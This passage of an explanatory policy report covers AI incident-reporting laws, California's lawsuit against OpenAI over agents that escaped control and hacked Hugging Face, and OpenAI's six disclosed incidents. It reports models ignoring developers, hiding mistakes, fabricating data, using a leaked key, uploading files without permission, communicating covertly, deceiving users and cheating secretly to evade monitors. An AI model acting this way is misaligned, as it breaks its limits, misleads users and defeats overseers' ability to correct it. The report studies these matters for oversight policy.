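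Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. According to Constantin, signatories have two days to tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The Hugging Face hack plausibly falls under the five-day rule, although it may not have been reportable in California.

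The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on these models or for giving it misleading information. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. But these rules govern what a company tells officials, so an executive can exaggerate or dismiss a danger in an interview without breaking them.

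| | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for serious breaches, 15 for serious harm | EU AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
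| OpenAI's own framework | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public | None in the framework |

Congress could override both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York act as "in tension with" the administration's push for comprehensive federal legislation. Congress had not passed such legislation when New York completed its amendments in spring 2026.

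A federal law would not have to weaken the reporting rules. California can already accept a report filed under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of one filed under state law, and New York can do the same if the developer sends it a copy.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important enforcement case so far relies mainly on older laws. In August 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In September he also said that his team was looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

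In November he sued OpenAI. The title page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 is still relevant because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. The unfair-competition law has long allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. If a court counted a million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

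The complaint accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when the victim told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

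No court has ruled on these allegations. Part of the case may depend on what people understood by "oversight". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A company could sincerely call that constant oversight even if the public reasonably took the term to mean that people were watching.

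The Attorney General is an elected politician, so he has his own reasons to make the danger sound large. The complaint calls it "hardly a stretch" that any product relying on a computer or the internet could be at risk. But the figure of 80 is more credible than most claims in a complaint, because OpenAI could easily show that it had never made such an admission.

### OpenAI's six reports

Two months before the lawsuit, on 16 September, OpenAI published its framework for disclosing misalignment. Any employee may flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline, and legal or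 security obligations can delay any report.

The first six reports all concerned unreleased research models or training runs:

- A model in the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model giving itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
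- A model used a leaked access key it had found online to look for companies' earnings. When that failed, it made the figures up.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal software store.
- Agents told to use only local files put a workbook on public sites so that other agents could fetch it.

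None of these cases caused injuries or damage on the scale at which SB 53 requires disclosure, so OpenAI probably disclosed more than the law demanded. The reports are also partly against its interest. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer".

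But OpenAI alone decides which cases qualify for disclosure. An employee who thinks it should disclose a case can appeal only to senior leadership, who may have the most to lose from publication. The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025, eleven months before the announcement. OpenAI describes all six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so it may have found that case months after it occurred. A deadline that starts with an internal review doesn't make a company find cases sooner.

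Readers also cannot work out what share of its incidents OpenAI has reported. Six reports cannot be compared directly with more than 80 losses of control, because one report can cover many events and inventing earnings figures may not count as a loss of control. OpenAI could partly address this by publishing how many cases its staff flag and how many it decides not to disclose.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. If the company wrote its new deadlines into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, California could fine it for missing them.

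### Penalties that reward a company for not looking

A developer has to know about an incident before it can report one. Suppose searching its old test records would cost a developer $1 million, and there is a 30% chance that they contain a serious incident. If the developer finds one, it must report it and expects to pay $20 million in penalties and lawsuits. Searching therefore costs $7 million on average.

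If the company does not search, outsiders might still discover the incident. If the chance of that is one in ten and the company would then pay $30 million, not searching costs it only $900,000 on average. At the same odds of discovery, the state would have to raise the cost of being caught above $233 million to make searching the cheaper choice.

With a safe harbour, which protects a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions, the cost of being caught could be much smaller. If prompt reporting spared the company the whole $20 million, searching would cost $1 million, and being caught would need to cost just over $33 million. American aviation has a limited safe harbour. Pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident.

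SB 53 takes a small step towards a safe harbour by punishing the failure to report an incident, not the incident itself. But it does not stop officials from using the report as evidence in another case. A stronger safe harbour would also need limits. Otherwise a company could wait until a journalist asked about an incident, then report it and escape punishment. People harmed by the incident should still be able to sue, so no safe harbour could remove all the legal risk of reporting.

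Hochberg found a related problem in a mathematical model of AI agent training. The agents can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly or report that a task is impossible. The developer withholds the reward when a monitor catches an agent cheating. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of secret cheating, and hiding reduces the agent's gain by a tenth of the reward, the agent gains more by cheating secretly than openly. When a task is impossible, it also gains more by cheating secretly than by reporting this, unless cheating itself greatly reduces the gain. The developer then sees fewer alarms and may conclude that the penalty has worked.

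The model deals with rewards for software, not fines for companies, so it is not evidence that legal penalties lead executives to hide incidents. It does show why outsiders should be careful when a developer says it has fixed a problem. The developer may sincerely believe this because its monitor has stopped flagging the problem, and the good-faith exception might then protect a false statement. Hochberg recommends that developers report incidents, attempted fixes and independent checks of the results to an independent body. In the model, agents can also lose their reason to cheat secretly if they are rewarded enough for honestly reporting that a task is impossible.

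### Too many reports, and reports that help attackers

California's narrow definition of an incident leaves out events that the public would want to know about, but a very broad one would make those events hard to find among trivial reports. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses, for example, can be punished for failing to report a suspicious transaction but seldom face consequences for reporting a harmless one. They filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

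Suppose an office can investigate 200 AI incidents a year. Under a narrow rule it receives 150 reports, of which 40 are serious, and it investigates them all. A broader rule brings in 10,000 reports, of which 80 are serious. If the office picked 200 at random, it would probably reach only one or two of the serious cases. Companies could help by sorting their reports by severity, but they could then put an embarrassing one near the bottom.

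Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing details of a company's safeguards could show attackers, or a misaligned model, how to get past them. They propose tiered disclosure, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted outside reviewers. For example, a developer might tell the public that it had tested its monitoring system, but tell only regulators and reviewers which attacks had succeeded. Jackson and colleagues also recommend tiered disclosure, together with independent evaluation.

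Both state laws already work partly this way. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company that redacts an embarrassing result as a "trade secret" therefore risks an investigator reading it later.

Confidential reports also avoid alerting competitors. Based on Ding's model, this may matter when a public warning might speed up a race. But the public has to trust officials to read the reports and act on them. Governments have their own reasons to keep AI companies happy, so an outside reviewer should be able to see at least a sample of the reports and say publicly whether the summaries match them.

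### Whether the rules also cover exaggerated danger

California's ban on misleading statements applies to exaggerating risk as well as understating it. A developer that invented a test result to make its model look catastrophically dangerous would violate the ban, and one that hid a real one to make its model look safe might too. The required summaries of risk assessments can also expose exaggeration, because a company has to publish unremarkable results along with alarming ones.

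The law will probably catch statements that understate the risk more often than statements that exaggerate it. A disaster gives investigators a reason to look for earlier false assurances, but nobody investigates when a predicted catastrophe does not happen. The duty to report incidents also helps only against understatement. And the ban on misleading statements covers only what developers say about their own models, so it does not stop a security vendor from exaggerating the danger or a rival from calling a sincere warning a stunt.

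Anthropic's Mythos announcement would probably have passed the test. In April the company had a checked sample to support its estimate, although reviewers later gave many of the flaws lower severity ratings than the model had. A count of software flaws is also probably not a statement about catastrophic risk as California defines it.

A stricter rule against exaggerated danger would silence some honest warnings. The eager company from the start of the report warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. Suppose a new penalty made it warn about only 20% of harmless models, but cautious lawyers also made it warn about only 45% of dangerous ones. If 20% of models are dangerous, a warning would raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to 36%, instead of 27%. But the company would now say nothing about 55% of dangerous models, up from 10%.

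Honest warnings are especially vulnerable to being punished as misleading if they are judged by what happens afterwards. When a company correctly warns of a 10% chance of disaster, no disaster will follow nine times out of ten. A fair rule would punish companies for misreporting their tests or claiming confidence they didn't have, but not for making uncertain forecasts.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that even the existing ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is probably safer. The law did not silence them in 2026, when Anthropic in particular warned more loudly than before. It may still have made individual statements vaguer, which would be hard to detect.

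California's lawsuit could have a stronger effect. The complaint notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that it therefore should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. That is a reasonable way to hold a company to its own words. If courts accept the argument, developers that warn of a risk and then don't act on it will face greater legal liability. Observers could then trust the remaining warnings more, but some companies would probably give fewer.

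## How to weigh a risk claim from an interested party

Most public claims about AI risk carry no legal penalty for being wrong, so observers have to judge them for themselves. They can do so in seven steps:

1. Split the claim into parts that someone could check separately.
2. For each part, ask what the sender would have said if the danger were absent.
3. Look for statements against the sender's interest.
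4. Estimate what any accompanying action cost the sender, and what the sender gained from it.
5. Count only sources that have evidence of their own.
6. Compare the claim with dated predictions that the sender made earlier.
7. Write down what would change the verdict.

An observer can follow all seven without deciding whether the sender is honest.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer warns that unskilled criminals could use its new model to break into hospitals and kill thousands of people. The warning contains at least three claims: that a novice can get into a typical hospital's network with the model's help, that criminals will obtain the model, and that they will do great harm before anyone stops them. A tester could check the first claim within weeks, but nobody can yet check the forecast of deaths. An observer should therefore estimate the likelihood of each claim separately.

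Suppose the observer gives the claim about novices a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. The developer warns as readily as the eager company from the start of the report, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

A rival then tries the model on a copy of a hospital network and concedes that the claim is right. The rival would rather have called the warning a stunt, so it might concede 40% of the time if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, a ratio of 4. Finally, an outside tester with no model to sell reports that novices succeeded. If its test gives this result for 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones, the ratio is 6.

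| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new item | Odds | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Developer's warning | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| Rival's grudging confirmation | 4 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Outside test | 6 | 36 to 4 | 90% |

The observer can multiply the ratios like this only if each source adds evidence of its own. Suppose the rival had never used the model and was only repeating the developer's announcement. It would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio would be 1 and the final figure would be 69%. Similarly, twenty news articles about one announcement are still one source. A president and the head of the NSA repeated McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate of cybercrime, which made it seem better supported although they added no new evidence.

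The developer's own warning hardly matters in this example, because an observer who ignored it would still arrive at 86%. People who argue about whether a developer is sincere would often learn more by asking who else has tried the model.

Before reading the tester's report, the observer should write down what each result would mean. For example, an observer who thinks the claim has a 60% chance of being true might raise that to 90% after a positive result and lower it to 15% after a negative one. If no result would change the observer's mind, the test is of no use to them.

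A test also has to be hard enough to tell models apart. Epoch AI found that many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were too easy. Both models scored close to the maximum, which hid a gap that harder tests later revealed.

### Admissions and earlier predictions

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, says that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". The head of an AI company would probably write this whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence. Anthropic also admits in its prospectus that it may become worse at measuring its models' alignment. This is stronger evidence, because a company without that problem would be unlikely to invent it.

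Admissions can also win a company more trust than they justify. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research in which managers who gave investors bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. An observer should believe the admission more readily but not extend the same trust to the rest of the document.

Old statements help show whether someone held a belief before they had a motive to promote it. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories could form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a similar case for slowing down, so he probably did not invent the argument to help sell Anthropic's shares, though he could have been wrong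 about it for all nine years.

To judge accuracy, an observer needs predictions with a date and a clear outcome. In September 2026, Amodei warned that models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That warning can be checked between March and September 2027, but the word "might" will make it hard to score. If he had said 30%, one failure would prove little, but an observer could check whether about six of twenty such predictions came true.

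Critics make predictions too. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The later delay counts somewhat against this view, but the remark is too vague for the delay to refute it, since a company can postpone one training run and go at nearly full speed with everything else.

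### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

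The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues. The project wants a far longer slowdown, so a low estimate suits its argument, but Lifland also wrote that the model was probably underestimating the delay slightly.

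A small effect on the danger doesn't mean that Anthropic gave up almost nothing. A restaurant that closes for a week to check its kitchen loses a week's takings, even though food poisoning in the city hardly falls because people eat elsewhere. Only the sender's loss helps to show whether the sender is sincere, however much or little the action reduces the danger.

If the next model would earn Anthropic an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matched it three months later, a six-week delay would halve that period and cost $1.5 billion, even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, and the company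 may recover some of the time in later stages of training.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models, some of them to alignment. Its current products stayed on sale, so it lost no existing revenue.

An observer has to weigh these costs against what the company gained. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. If the number of shares had not changed since the public sale, the company's market value rose by roughly $130 billion, far more than the delay could plausibly have cost. Anthropic could not have counted on this gain, and other news may have caused much of it.

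Caution also helps with recruitment, as Amodei acknowledges when explaining how he thinks Anthropic improves the industry. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then become more interested in the practice.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is only sometimes true and adds that outside pressure has occasionally forced the company to act.

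The delay may have an innocent explanation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. A shortage of computing power, which the company listed as a risk in its prospectus, could also have forced it to wait. In either case, Anthropic would be presenting a delay that would have happened anyway as a sacrifice. Another commenter expected an employee to expose a fake delay. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but employees might not bother to correct a flattering description.

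These invented figures show how much such an action can prove. Suppose a company that thinks its security and alignment are inadequate would announce a delay like this 30% of the time, and a company that doesn't would announce one 10% of the time, for publicity or because the gap was convenient. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is then 3.

Sincere leaders can still be wrong about the danger. Suppose they would think their precautions inadequate in 80% of cases where the next model was dangerous and 50% of cases where it was not. Suppose also that they would announce a delay 30% of the time when they thought their precautions inadequate and 10% of the time when they did not. They would then announce a delay in 26% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones. The announcement would be three times as likely when leaders thought their precautions inadequate as when they did not, but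 only 1.3 times as likely when the model was dangerous as when it was harmless.

Anthropic's delay is therefore moderate evidence that its leaders are sincere, and weak evidence that they are right. Amodei says the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If they confirmed that the training run had been ready to start in November, and that the computers had not gone to another large run, the evidence of sincerity would be much stronger. It would be weaker if Anthropic released its next model as soon as one would have expected without a delay.

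### What OpenAI's shelving cost

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. A company that wanted publicity for its caution would more likely have announced the decision itself. OpenAI could have leaked the story, but it had good reason to want different headlines shortly before its annual developer conference.

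Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes an explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or describe its own work well enough. The Journal reported that it was also more deceptive. These are statements against interest, because OpenAI sells similar models to businesses that rely on them to report their work truthfully.

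By skipping the release, OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product and something new to show at the conference. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. If OpenAI already expected to have a better version within weeks, it lost little by skipping this one.

Jain's reasons would also make sense to a company that cared only about sales, since customers would complain about an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution, because California was already investigating how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had released a model it knew to be deceptive, a plaintiff could have used that decision against it.

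These explanations weaken the case that OpenAI sacrificed anything for safety, but they support the claim that the model misbehaved. A company worried about complaints or lawsuits over a model presumably has evidence that something is wrong with it. So the shelving is good evidence of what OpenAI found in its tests, but not much evidence about whether such models could cause a catastrophe. This assessment could change if OpenAI let an outsider compare the shelved model with the one it released. If both behaved equally badly, OpenAI probably didn't shelve the first one for safety.

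### Why a warning about motives is not enough

Journalists and officials often handle an interested source by disclosing the interest, for example by mentioning that a person worried about AI owns shares in an AI company. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether this kind of disclosure protects the listener.

In their experiment, estimators guessed the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only from a distance, for about ten seconds. Advisers examined the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The experimenters told only some estimators about this conflict of interest. The figures are rounded averages.

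| Adviser's situation | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, guessing about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 below for those who did not know. But disclosure had also raised the advice by $4, so the informed estimators still guessed higher.

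Cain and colleagues give two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Some felt freer to mislead people who had been warned, and some inflated their advice because they expected the listener to discount it. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, suggests instead that people trust an adviser who admits a conflict. That could happen in other settings, but these estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure.

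The same three researchers examined both motives again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and again found that disclosure could hurt the people it was meant to protect. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes two experiments with more encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice.

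Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was plainly dishonest. A doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug, by contrast, can usually believe, or at least claim, that it is the best treatment. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection is reasonable.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and concluded that compulsory disclosure could make advice worse, and might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. The paper cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. It also cites evidence that a federal law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors, and that the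 money went to fewer doctors in larger amounts.

AI developers speak about risk often enough to build a reputation, and rivals watch them closely. But if an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, nobody can show that the executive is lying, because almost any number is defensible. Asking the executive for a claim that someone can check will probably help more than disclosing their shareholding.

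Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain's dissertation describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses moved towards that arbitrary year. An observer can partly guard against this by writing down an estimate before reading the company's. Likelihood ratios also help, because the observer has to decide exactly how much to discount a claim.

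### How likely a danger must be before acting

A regulator can act on a warning without believing it. How likely the danger must be to justify acting depends on how the harm from responding to a false alarm compares with the harm from ignoring a true one. Suppose a response would do a net harm of C if the danger was not real and a net good of B if it was. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting is better than doing nothing when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + B).

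Different responses to the same warning therefore need different amounts of evidence. The table uses invented figures for the hospital example and treats the danger as real if the claim about novices is true.

| Response | Cost if the danger is not real (C) | Net benefit if it is real (B) | Better than nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order an outside test | $5 million | $495 million | 1% |
| Delay the release | $500 million | $750 million | 40% |
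| Ban the model | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | 80% |

At the original 20% chance, the regulator should order the test but not delay the release. The developer's warning raises the chance to 27%, which doesn't change that decision. The rival's confirmation raises it to 60%, which justifies a delay. The outside test raises it to 90%, which makes a ban the best choice, because a ban is better than a delay when the chance is above 88%.

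If the rival was only repeating the developer, the chance is 69%, and the regulator should delay the release but not ban the model. A regulator who counted the rival as an independent source would ban the model, which would do more harm than good on average.

Very large dangers can make this rule easy to abuse unless a precaution is credited only with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $10 billion precaution would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen, the precaution's expected benefit is $100 billion, so the chance of catastrophe must be at least 10% to justify it. Counting the full $10 trillion as the benefit would lower that threshold to 0.1%, and any company that wanted the precaution could then get it by issuing a frightening warning.

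Estimates like the AI Futures Project's 2 to 3 days are useful to a regulator deciding whether to require similar delays from every company, because the regulator needs to know how much such delays would improve safety. The estimates are little evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere.

### Tying a rule to a test result

Regulators can also avoid relying on anyone's forecast by deciding in advance which test result will trigger which duty. OpenAI has set itself a rule like this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported early signs that OpenAI's model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a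 person guiding each step. OpenAI's rule requires stronger safeguards for such a model, whether or not anyone expects an attack.

But OpenAI wrote the rule, judges the results and can change both. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

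On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits for the industry. According to a partly automated summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal does not specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass. Those details matter most, because a company could agree to the principle and then argue for a threshold its own model would never reach.

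A regulator could be more specific. Suppose an outside tester gives each model ten attempts to take over a defended network, and five successes trigger a delay until the developer has better safeguards. With so few attempts, luck matters a lot. A model that succeeds 60% of the time in the long run would still avoid the delay about one time in six, and one that succeeds 30% of the time would trigger it about 15% of the time. With 100 attempts and a trigger of 50 successes, each error would happen less than 2% of the time.

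More attempts would not help if the developer supplied the wrong model. The AI Security Institute's first test of Mythos Preview used an earlier version than the one Anthropic's partners had, and understated what those partners could do. A rule would have to cover the strongest version in use, including any version used only inside the company. Models that perform below their abilities when they recognise a test are a harder problem, and the regulator might need a lower trigger to allow for them.

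Lifland doubts that any such rule can avoid disputed judgements, because people currently measure risk poorly. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. This would require no forecast or test of what a model can do, but it would also restrict harmless research.

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's version would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates a delay of about two to four weeks for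 similar milestones. These two analyses use the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

A waiting period would start automatically, but somebody would still have to decide whether a new model was capable enough to trigger it. Regulators have to judge risk to write any of these rules, but they can do so before they know whose model will be affected, when companies have less reason to argue for a particular answer.
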